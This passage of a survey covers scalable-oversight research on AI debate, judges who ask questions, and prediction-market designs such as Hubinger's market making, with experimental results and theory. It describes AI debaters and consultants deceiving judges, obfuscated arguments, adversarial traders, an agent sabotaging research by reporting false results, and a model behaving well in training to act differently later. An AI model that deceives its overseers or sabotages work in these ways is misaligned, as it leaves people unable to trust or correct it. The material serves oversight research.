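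In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but said it does not solve the examples from 2020. Solving them requires telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both does not do that. Irving agreed that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could identify cases where the debaters would know which part contained a flaw if there were one. That would let a judge trust some long, delicate proofs, including the proof behind a primality test.

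If a model knows something only from patterns it learned in training, there may be no suitable argument for it, which is also a problem for full written arguments. Barnes gives the example of translating from a language for which nobody has parallel texts. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* raises the same concern about judging which research plans are promising.

### A test with small language models

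In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to use prover-estimator debate to train Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters on questions from QuALITY. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct, and a stronger model, such as GPT-5 mini, acted as the judge. They updated Bob in every round of training and Alice in every fifth.

Neither debater clearly improved. With the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Alice's behaviour barely changed from the original model's. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the parts had little connection to the claim they were meant to support. Bob gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even though he could read the story.

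Guan and Hou argue that the failure comes from a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and is not merely a matter of scale. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the debaters were too weak to split a claim sensibly. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days, and the debates had to be shallow. Guan and Hou also trained Bob to match the stronger model's labels for individual parts instead of using the protocol's own rewards, and they did not test arguments with hidden flaws. Much more capable debaters might still fail, but these results give little reason to expect that they would.

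The best evidence about obfuscation in practice still comes from the work with human debaters. UK AISI notes in the online version of the safety case sketch that most debate experiments have used QuALITY and simple protocols with few levels. It lists whether obfuscated arguments emerge in training as an open question. Irving added in a comment on the 2025 post that later experiments had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem.

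### What a safety case would need from the protocol

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.
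2. At that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the fraction small while the agent is in use.
4. That many errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The debate protocol has to support the second claim and part of the first. Honesty must be the best strategy at equilibrium, and debaters with realistic computing power must be able to play it. The sketch compares debate with an infeasible procedure in which people judge every branch of the argument. A good protocol should reach the same answers by following one path. Obfuscated arguments prevent this because the full procedure would expose a flaw that the debaters cannot find.

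The sketch was written with prover-estimator debate in mind. It needs evidence that small errors in the parts would not change the result, but its authors did not know how to provide this and left that box in their diagram empty. If an argument is unstable, they expect the protocol to return no answer, which is safe but not useful. They do not know how many important questions in AI research have stable arguments.

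Stability would not prevent the trick with the word "iceberg" either. Cross-examination catches it, but prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination.

The judges' mistakes may be harder to deal with. Random errors should average out over training, but shared biases will not. In the discussion of the 2025 post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people consistently found positive-sounding claims more probable. Alice could choose parts that exploit the bias. Bob would then lose points either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting his own earlier estimates. Irving replied that such a bias can make even the full procedure give wrong answers, and then a protocol that reproduces those answers would be wrong too. One remedy in the sketch is to let debaters block claims they expect people to be biased about.

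## A judge who asks questions during the debate

In most of the protocols described so far, the judge stays silent until the end. If a debater leaves out a fact or uses a word in two senses, the judge has to rely on the opponent to point it out. A judge who takes turns can ask about it. Researchers tried this on the QuALITY reading questions after two experiments in which silent judges gained nothing from reading arguments.

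### Arguments that did not help readers

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. 194 crowdworkers chose between the answers, with 90 seconds per question and access to the story. They did best with the story and the quotations, and adding the arguments brought no clear benefit. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither side answered the other.

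A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), tested this by adding one reply to each argument. The 16 judges had up to five minutes per judgement and could abstain. With the arguments and replies, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. With only the story and the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the incentives so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the judges were wrong about 13% of the time in both conditions.

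In both experiments, the judges could skim the story, so the arguments had to be more useful than skimming. The debaters also knew that nobody would challenge their last statement, and the judges could not ask about anything they had missed.

Replies may matter more on harder questions. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the judge could not see the story the questions were about. On easy questions, the judge answered correctly 82.5% of the time after a debate and 82.2% after reading two consultants who never answered each other. On hard questions, the figures were 65.7% and 62.0%.

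### A judge who decides when to stop

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took the story away from the judge and let the judge speak. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. A debate ran as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and the two answers, and says how likely each answer is to be right.
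2. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, and gives new probabilities, which the debaters can see.
4. Debater A replies, and then debater B.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the judge ends the debate.

Each turn had a limit of 750 characters, and debaters could use up to 250 of them for quotations from the story.

After pilot debates, the researchers chose to have the debaters open simultaneously and then alternate. Simultaneous openings keep either debater from framing the question first. They also force a dishonest debater to invent a convincing account without having seen the honest one. Alternating turns made the rest of the argument easier for the judge to follow.

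In some of the pilots, the judge was silent and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Debaters often could not tell whether they had dealt with a point, so opponents could bait them into arguing it again. Judges sometimes had basic confusions that nobody cleared up. Honest debaters also tended to stop too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been.

Letting the judge decide how long the debate runs also weakens the advantage of speaking last. Neither debater can be sure that a statement will be the last one, so a debater who lies always risks a rebuttal.

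#### Paying for another round

The researchers ranked the judges by their average score. For each debate, the score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge extended the debate. A judge who says 50% straight away scores −1. A judge who is 90% confident, and is right 90% of the time at that level of confidence, scores −0.47 on average before any charge for length. At 92%, the average is −0.40. One more round is therefore worth its price if the judge expects it to raise their confidence from 90% to 92%.

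Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability that the judge finally gave to their answer. Debaters were not penalized for longer debates, because a penalty would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

The researchers compared these debates with consultancies, in which the lone expert defended the wrong answer half the time. They also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

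| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

When the debaters and consultants were human, judges were ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and debate took fewer rounds. The difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and it remained narrowly significant when the researchers adjusted for which judges took part. They had added consultancy months after the debates began. In the other three formats, the average judge would have scored better by answering 50% at the start and stopping there.

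Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 deceived judges much less often. Judges were right in 87% of the consultancies where it defended the wrong answer and in 74% of those where it defended the right one, perhaps because its lies were easy to spot. We can therefore learn little from the GPT-4 results about a judge who questions a skilled liar.

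#### Why the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues examined every session between people that ended in a wrong verdict, about two dozen in each format. A wrong verdict could have more than one cause. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had not used important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument. In 33%, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters had no chance to correct the judge's reasoning. The researchers suggest requiring an extra round in both situations.

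In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In regular feedback sessions, the participants discussed tactics for getting it. A judge could ask the consultant to extend a particular quotation, request passages from the beginning and end of the story, or describe the case for the other answer and see how the consultant attacked it. Dishonest consultants could act cooperative or say that the story contained no evidence for the other side. A judge has less of this probing to do in a debate because the opponent has read the story and wants to reveal whatever a dishonest debater is hiding.

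### Debates with and without questions

The 2023 experiment differed from the 2022 ones in several ways at once, and it did not measure how accurate the judges would have been if they had not asked questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared judges' accuracy with and without questions.

The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. A debater wrote 16 versions of each statement, and a model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates had three rounds, and in each round both debaters simultaneously wrote up to 150 words each. The judge read the finished transcript in the static version, but could comment or ask questions between rounds in the interactive version. The main test used 21 human judges and 47 QuALITY questions.

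| | People | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No help and no story | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Human judges were exactly as accurate in interactive debates, where they could ask questions, as in static ones. This surprised the researchers, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is unclear. On a larger set of 400 questions, AI judges were less accurate in interactive debates, where GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters, than in static ones.

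The errors suggest that questions helped so little because the human judges, who had not read the story, did not know which passages to ask for. The honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the debates these judges got wrong, but had failed to address a judge's question in only 5%.

The experiment tested the effect of letting the judge ask questions, but not of letting the judge end the debate. Every debate ran for three rounds, partly because Michael and colleagues had found that judges stopped too early. With a sample of 47 questions, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

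Questions seem more useful when there is no opponent. When Khan and colleagues extended the sessions to as many as six rounds, AI judges became more accurate in consultancies but not in debates, and the weaker judges got worse at judging debates after two rounds. The researchers think repeated questioning made the judges less inclined to go along with the consultant. Still, in 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

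A silent judge who is unsure can also decline to give a verdict. When Khan and colleagues discarded the verdicts from static debates in which the judge was less than 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them.

### Judges who check for themselves

Both experiments are old for this field, and both hid the story from the judge. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues studied debates about programming problems and the visual logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the judge could see everything. They did not let the judge ask questions because a pilot had found no significant effect on accuracy.

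One AI, the proposer, writes a solution, and another, the critic, says whether it agrees. They then exchange two rounds of simultaneous statements, and a weaker AI judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy used for comparison, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Nobody assigns the proposer a wrong answer to defend, so this consultancy is a fairer comparison for debate than the earlier ones.

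The researchers measured the judges by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
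| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant |

In the three pairings that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. Neither was true in the other two pairings. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had done its own checking. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, where it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. The successful judges did their own checking in at least 91% of debates.

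Five pairings are too few to separate the effect of these two conditions from that of general ability, since the successful pairings were also the most capable. For the first pairing, the gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. It fell to 3.3 points when they kept the original instructions but used a stronger judge, because that judge needed less help.

These results suggest that the judge's own checking matters more than its chance to ask questions. A judge that does not test a criticism already made in the debate probably would not test the answers to its questions either.

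### One AI that has to pass the judge's checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses questions as checks on a claim made by one AI, with no opponent. A person decides whether to accept the claim and may ask anything, but only checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim count as evidence, so a persuasive explanation does not count.

Suppose an AI has drawn up a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for example that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, and the AI has to point to the entries that show the schedule meets it. The organiser compares those entries with the original records. If the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, each round has a 1% chance of checking that requirement, whatever the AI says.

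The organiser can also make mistakes. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and c the lowest probability that the organiser carries it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by this number. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, the organiser accepts a claim only when the evidence reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05. The organiser rejects the claim if it fails any check.

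With 100 requirements, q is 0.99. If c is 0.9, a false claim passes each check with probability at most 0.991, so the organiser needs 332 passes in a row, but the paper's example allows only 20 checks. Random questions are a poor way to find a single hidden conflict, as they were in the protocols that rewind one AI.

#### When small checks are better than one big one

A person needs fewer checks when each one is more likely to expose an error. Suppose an AI claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers. The person could redo the whole multiplication, or run a quick random test that catches a wrong product at least half the time. The paper compares these two methods, with a target of accepting a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time.

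| | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five quick tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The full multiplication misses the first target because the example assumes that the person makes a mistake 6.2% of the time. The quick tests meet both targets, but only because the example assumes that people carry out each one correctly about 99% of the time. If the full multiplication were somewhat easier, it would meet both targets too. Nobody has yet measured these error rates in people.

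Asking too many questions can also make a review less reliable. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail because of a poor answer or a mistake by the person. In another of the paper's examples, any review with two to eleven checks meets the targets, but a review with twelve does not.

Follow-up questions could also let a dishonest AI steer the review away from a problem, because its answers influence what the person asks next. The proposed remedy is to reserve a fixed share of the rounds, on average, for random checks, and to count only those checks when estimating the chance of catching an error.

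#### AI models as questioners

The paper also describes simulations in which one AI model questioned another. The questioner chose its own questions instead of using checks with known error rates, so the simulations do not test the guarantees. However, they do show that the results depend heavily on which model asks the questions.

On the science test GPQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Haiku accepted an answer that Sonnet had never changed, that answer was right 93.5% of the time. In the remaining cases, Sonnet's final answer was right 51.1% of the time. When Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6.1% of cases. This rose to 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that it was facing a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence.

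On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of expert questions, the same questioner did not help. Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and 25.0% of the right ones. It may have lacked the knowledge to ask about the parts that mattered.

### What an interactive judge costs

A judge's questions have one clear use in debate, which is to counter evasion. In OpenAI's experiments with people, dishonest debaters dodged their opponents' questions, and the judges lost track. A judge who can speak can insist on an answer and warn that silence will count against the debater. Michael and colleagues recommend letting judges set such rules. But an opponent can also point out an evasion, and Khan and colleagues found that involving the judge did not improve accuracy. A silent judge is therefore the better choice for debates about a hidden text, unless the debaters are unusually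 evasive. The judge's questions matter more in consultancy, where nobody else will challenge the expert.

Questions take up the judge's time in every round, and the judge has to wait for the replies. Stopping early can save some of this time, but the judges in the 2023 experiment often reached the wrong verdict because they stopped too early.

The outcome also depends more on who is judging when the judge asks questions. In the debates between people, the two best judges were right in all of their 36 debates combined, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. The average was 84%, so some judges were much weaker. Part of this variation is luck, and silent judges differ in skill too, but a judge who asks questions can also lead the debate in the wrong direction. Revealing doubts helps the honest debater see what still needs explaining, but it also shows the liar which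 story is working.

Any number of people can judge a finished transcript. Khan and colleagues combined the verdicts of up to six people on the same question, which raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. If judges ask their own questions during the debate, each additional judge needs a new debate or has to judge one that someone else's questions steered.

This matters most in training, which may require far more verdicts than people can provide. Developers often train a reward model, an AI that predicts how people would rate a finished answer, and use its scores instead of human ratings. To replace a judge who asks questions, the model would also have to ask what a person would have asked at every turn. Michael and colleagues propose training a judge model on debates judged by people and continuing to correct it with new human verdicts as the debaters improve. They warn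 that such a model might rely on what it already knows about the question being debated and ignore the debate. Its verdicts could then look accurate in tests while giving the debaters little reason to argue honestly.

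## Markets that predict the judge's verdict

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes training a model to predict the judge's verdict and using it as the finished product, not just as a stand-in for the judge during training. The predictor is meant to estimate what a person would conclude about a question after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model, the trader, looks for arguments that change the estimate. The trader has no fixed side, so it can argue for a claim in one step and against it in the next.

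### From a first guess to a stable prediction

For a yes-or-no question, training runs as follows:

1. The predictor gives the probability that the judge will finally answer yes.
2. The trader writes the argument that it expects to move this prediction furthest, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new prediction.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no argument moves the prediction, or until the exchange reaches a set length.
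5. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

The predictor's penalty depends on how far each prediction was from the judge's final probability. The trader's reward for an argument is how much the argument changes the prediction, |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|, where pₜ and pₜ₊₁ are the predictions before and after it.

Suppose the question is whether a dam is safe, and the predictor starts at 60%. The trader reports a crack, the prediction falls to 25%, and the trader earns 0.35. The trader then adds that engineers repaired the crack last year, the prediction rises to 70%, and the trader earns 0.45. Nothing else moves the prediction, and the judge reads both arguments and also settles on 70%. The predictor is penalized for its 60% and penalized more for its 25%. Over many such questions, it should learn to start at the judge's final answer, because it can foresee the arguments. The trader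 then can't earn anything, so the developers discard it and keep the predictor.

The name "market making" comes from prediction markets, where people buy shares that pay $1 if a claim turns out to be true. Suppose a share costs 50 cents, and a trader can do something that raises the claim's probability to 80%. A trader who first spends $100 on 200 shares ends up with shares worth $160 on average. If nobody can make money this way, the price must already take into account everything that traders could do. In market making, the claim is that the judge will say yes, and traders can change its probability with arguments.

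### A trader who does not plan ahead

Katja Grace had earlier suggested a way to hire an expert you don't trust. In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, the expert can choose which evidence to show you but cannot fake it, and you pay them each time you change your mind. An expert who left you with the wrong conclusion would miss out on the payment for correcting it.

Paul Christiano concluded that this would not work, because the expert could split the evidence into small pieces to collect more payments. Suppose you lean slightly towards no, and the expert has two facts for yes and two equally strong facts for no. You change your mind four times if the expert alternates between the two sides, but only twice if they show you both facts for yes and then both for no.

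Hubinger's solution is a myopic trader, which maximizes only the reward for its current argument. Such a trader presents at once everything that pushes the prediction in one direction. In turn-taking debate, by contrast, a debater plans several turns ahead, like a Go player. Debate still needs debaters that don't plan beyond the current debate, since a model that did might behave well in training in order to act differently later. Hubinger expects it to be easier to detect whether a model plans ahead at all than how far ahead. If so, market making would be easier to check for this kind of deception, but nobody has tested this.

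The other intended advantage is that the judge can hear more than two positions. For an open question, the predictor gives a probability for each possible answer, and the trader can argue for any of them. In a debate, the judge hears only the two answers the debaters chose.

### The claim that market making reaches R

A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that market making gives the judge a harder job than debate does. A debate judge has to decide which of two arguments is better, whereas a market-making judge has to work out the right answer from arguments that no opponent challenges. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. Two debaters could keep halving the list until the judge had only one number to check. Without an opponent to pick the disputed half, the judge would have to check 1,023 additions. The commenter concluded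 that market making can solve only problems in NP, whereas debate can solve problems in PSPACE.

Hubinger replied that the trader could cite the predictor's own predictions. For the list 3, 5, 2, 7, the judge accepts a total only if it equals the sum of the predictor's totals for the two halves. If the predictor gives 8 and 9 for the halves but 18 for the whole list, the trader can earn a reward by pointing out the mismatch. The same rule applies to each half, down to single numbers, which the judge can check directly. A predictor that leaves the trader nothing to earn must therefore be right about lists of any length, and the judge needs to read only one argument.

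*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) extends this argument to R, the class of all yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in finite time. The judge checks one step of the algorithm and relies on the predictor for the rest. Because the data may be too large to read, arguments can contain pointers, which are references to stored text that the judge can open piece by piece. Without pointers, the method reaches EXP. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* gives an updated list of these results, which places the version without pointers between ordinary debate and debate with cross-examination, and the version with pointers above both.

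The proof makes strong assumptions. Both models must be optimal. The judge must be able to carry out any polynomial-time computation without error and question the models freely, and must ignore every argument that does not have the prescribed form.

The commenter doubted that a judge could safely rely on predictions that nobody had checked. Two wrong predictions can support each other. For example, "8 − 5 = 2" follows from "2 + 5 = 8", and vice versa. Hubinger answered that the judge could, in theory, insist that each argument refer only to simpler questions. Another commenter suggested that a half-trained predictor would get the simple cases right first, and that correct answers would then spread to harder ones. The first commenter accepted this for arithmetic but pointed out that it is often unclear which of two questions is simpler. In a debate, an opponent can expose a circular argument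 if it fits in the transcript.

Training might also never converge. Suppose a thousand coins lie on a table, and the question is how many show heads. The judge can look at only a few of them and assumes that half of the others are heads. If the trader reveals coins at random, each one changes the judge's estimate by 0.5. The predictor can see every coin but can't predict which ones the trader will reveal, so the trader earns about 0.5 at every step. The trader would earn nothing if the predictor gave the true number from the start.

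Hubinger replied that such a trader is not myopic in the required sense, because it benefits from how its own habits have shaped the predictor. When the commenter asked how to train a trader without this flaw, Hubinger suggested rewarding each step separately and using tools that inspect the model's internals, but said it was unclear whether this would work. The claim about R therefore describes a stable state that training may not reach. A commenter on the complexity post objected more broadly that if no physical machine can solve problems this hard, a proof about models that do solve them cannot show that real models are safe.

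### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Hubinger's trader is paid for moving the prediction, even if it moves it away from the truth. Other markets pay traders only for moving the price towards the eventual outcome. The standard method is the logarithmic market scoring rule, devised by the economist Robin Hanson. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, define a trader's payoff as

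b × ln(new probability of the actual outcome ÷ old probability of that outcome)

where b is a constant that sets the size of the stakes. Suppose a trader is 80% sure that a claim is true, and its price is 0.5:

| Trader moves the price to | Payoff if the claim is true | Payoff if it is false | Average payoff the trader expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.34b | −0.51b | 0.17b |
| 0.8 | 0.47b | −0.92b | 0.19b |
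| 0.9 | 0.59b | −1.61b | 0.15b |

In the middle row, the trader gains b·ln(1.6) if the claim is true and loses b·ln(2.5) if it is false. The trader expects to earn most by moving the price to 0.8, its honest estimate. The same is true for any other belief, so the rule rewards honest reporting. On a yes-or-no question that starts at 0.5, the market's operator can lose at most b·ln(2), or about 0.69b. Adding traders does not raise this limit, because each trader's payoff is measured from the previous trader's price.

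"Actual outcome" here means whatever result the operator uses to settle the market, such as the official count for an election. For a question that people cannot answer unaided, it might be a judge's verdict. Suppose a claim is false and every trader knows it, but there is an 80% chance that the judge will rule it true. On average, a trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.19b, and one who moves it from 0.5 to 0.2 loses 0.64b. The rule still rewards honest forecasts of the verdict, even when traders expect the verdict to be wrong.

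Hossain and colleagues describe an earlier design, by Srinivasan and colleagues, that doesn't need an outcome to settle the market. The market ends at a random time, and earlier traders earn more the better they predicted the last trader's report. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but another trader's belief settles the market.

### Two experiments with language models

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a version of Hubinger's procedure with 16 language models. In each trial, one copy of a model, the predictor, gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. Another copy, the trader, then wrote one sentence to move that probability as far as possible, and was told not to make anything up.

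The exchange ended after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. This is a loose test of stability, because probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.62 would pass even though the answer has changed from no to yes.

The questions covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday moral dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0), and two kinds of moral judgement (from ETHICS). The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a model's first predictions to its last.

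| Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS: common sense | ETHICS: justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five GPT models | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Seven Qwen3 models | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Four Llama 3 models | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. Qwen3 14B gained 20 points on the justice questions, while the two gpt-oss models in the GPT group became less accurate on four of the five sets. Most of the Llama group's gain on TruthfulQA came from its largest model, which improved by 17 points, compared with an average of one point for the other three.

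Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate produced larger gains over its starting point in some configurations. They did not use a human judge or train the models with market rewards, and they scored the predictions against the benchmarks' answers. The experiment therefore shows that a challenge can improve some models' answers, but it does not test whether a model can learn to predict a person's considered verdict. Some of the improvement may come simply from giving the predictor several chances to reconsider.

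*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested a logarithmic market with ten traders, all copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The traders bet on which of two answers to a TruthfulQA question was right. They started with $100 each and traded in random order for three rounds, seeing the current price but no arguments. The answer key determined the payouts. Some traders were adversaries, told to work out the right answer and bet against it.

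For comparison, the researchers had the same kinds of agents discuss the questions over two rounds, giving reasons for their answers, with no judge.

| Honest agents | Adversaries | Market accuracy | Discussion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

A single agent was right 70.2% of the time, more often than the market with any of these mixtures of honest and adversarial agents. Discussion did better than the market when at least half the agents were honest, probably because honest agents could share their reasons as well as their confidence. When most of the agents were adversaries, the adversaries spread misleading arguments through discussion.

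The market gained little from having ten traders because they tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation between two honest traders' errors, ρ, was about 0.70. Begin and colleagues estimate how many independent forecasters N such traders are worth with the formula

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten traders, this gives about 1.4, and adding more traders barely changes the figure. Accuracy was about the same with 40 traders as with five. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, a common step in making chatbots helpful, raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one model. Pairs of traders from different model families had a correlation of only 0.40. A predictor and trader that are copies of the same model may also share blind spots, and the trader would then miss the arguments most useful to the predictor.

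In another test, Begin and colleagues programmed the adversaries not to bet when the price of the true answer was above 0.65. With nine adversaries, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 75.2%. The researchers interpret this as the market deterring manipulation, because pushing down a high price is expensive. However, the test built in that restraint, and an adversary that cared more about causing a wrong answer than about money might keep betting. The researchers also treat the result as an upper bound, since their traders were overconfident and bet too heavily.

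### Paying for information

A price does not include the reasons behind it, so two designs from 2026 pay traders for their contributions as well as their forecasts.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) starts with a buyer who can inspect information before paying for it. Inspection alone isn't enough to get the whole truth from a seller. Suppose the buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. One fact raises the estimate to 40%, and a second puts the first in context and lowers it to 20%. If the buyer's forecasts earn a logarithmic score, the first fact alone seems to be worth 0.31 points, but the two together are worth only 0.04, so a seller who knows both will reveal only the first.

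The proposed remedy for markets is to let the buyer purchase information about the information on offer, then information about that, and so on to a fixed depth. An AI agent inspects each offer and forgets whatever it does not buy, so sellers can show their information without giving it away. The agent keeps everything it buys for later decisions. For example, the agent might learn that raw legumes are toxic and then, while deciding whether to buy that fact, learn that boiling removes the toxin. If it forgot the second fact before choosing a meal, it would avoid legumes altogether.

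To train AI models, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a method that generalises market making. Copies of a model take turns adding information, and after each addition a person notes what they would decide. At the end, the person uses everything learned to estimate how much each addition improved the decision. The reward for an addition is that estimate minus the cost of the information. In the example above, the final forecast is 20%. The first fact moved the forecast too far, so revealing it loses 0.05 points, while revealing the second gains 0.09. Hubinger's trader would have earned a reward for both.

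At equilibrium, the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably add to, so the others stay silent. But this may not be the best information available if the truth is hard to defend. Suppose a true fact would improve a decision by 1 point, an easy but misleading reply would cancel the improvement, and answering that reply would take 100 points' worth of resources. The first copy won't offer the fact, because it expects the reply to go unanswered. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for their information market, but their analysis of training is theoretical.

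Hossain and colleagues add evidence to the logarithmic market by lowering b as the quality of the submitted evidence rises. A trader's payoff is then

b(after) × ln(new probability) − b(before) × ln(old probability)

with both probabilities referring to the actual outcome. Suppose the price is 0.5, and a trader submits evidence that lowers b from 100 to 90 but leaves the price unchanged. The trader earns 10 × ln(2), or about 6.9, whatever the outcome. If the price is 0.9 and the trader thinks it is right, the same evidence earns about 3.3 on average. Evidence therefore pays most when the market is most uncertain.

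The evidence that traders submit can also settle the market. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, traders bet on which of two AI models is better at a task, and the evidence is test questions with answers. Once traders have submitted a set number of questions, the market picks a winner at random, with better odds for the model that answered more of them correctly. The randomness limits how much a trader can gain by holding back questions that would hurt its bet.

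The proof limits the effect of withholding evidence to |E| ÷ (τK), where |E| is the number of questions the trader holds, K is the total number needed, and τ is a setting that controls the randomness. If a trader holds 10 of 100 questions and τ is 1, withholding them can shift the trader's beliefs about the outcome by at most 0.1 in total. But this protection makes the outcome less informative. With τ at 1, a model that answers 90% of the questions correctly has only a 57% chance of beating one that answers 60%. Hossain and colleagues point out that the operator can still look at the test results directly. Someone also has to check that the submitted answers are right. The paper proposes an AI judge for this, and traders can stake money to dispute its decisions.

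### How often a person has to settle a question

Hubinger's procedure requires a human judge to read all the arguments and give a verdict on every training question. Once trained, the predictor can answer without a judge, but so can a debater if developers use only its first answer.

To reduce the number of verdicts needed, a judge could settle only one market in 20, chosen at random after trading closes, and the operator could multiply that market's payoffs by 20. The traders' average payoffs would stay the same, so honest forecasts would still be best. But the loss of 0.92b in the earlier example would become about 18b, and 19 markets out of 20 would provide no feedback. A model learning from these rewards would probably need many more markets.

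Some questions may also take too long to settle. One commenter asked Hubinger to imagine asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea, a question people have since argued about for centuries. If training always stops after a fixed number of arguments, the predictor may learn to forecast a half-formed opinion. Hubinger intended to stop only when the predictions settled, but could not say how the predictor would handle questions that take longer to settle than any it had seen in training. Hubinger guessed that if current methods were scaled up, the predictor would try to deceive its users.

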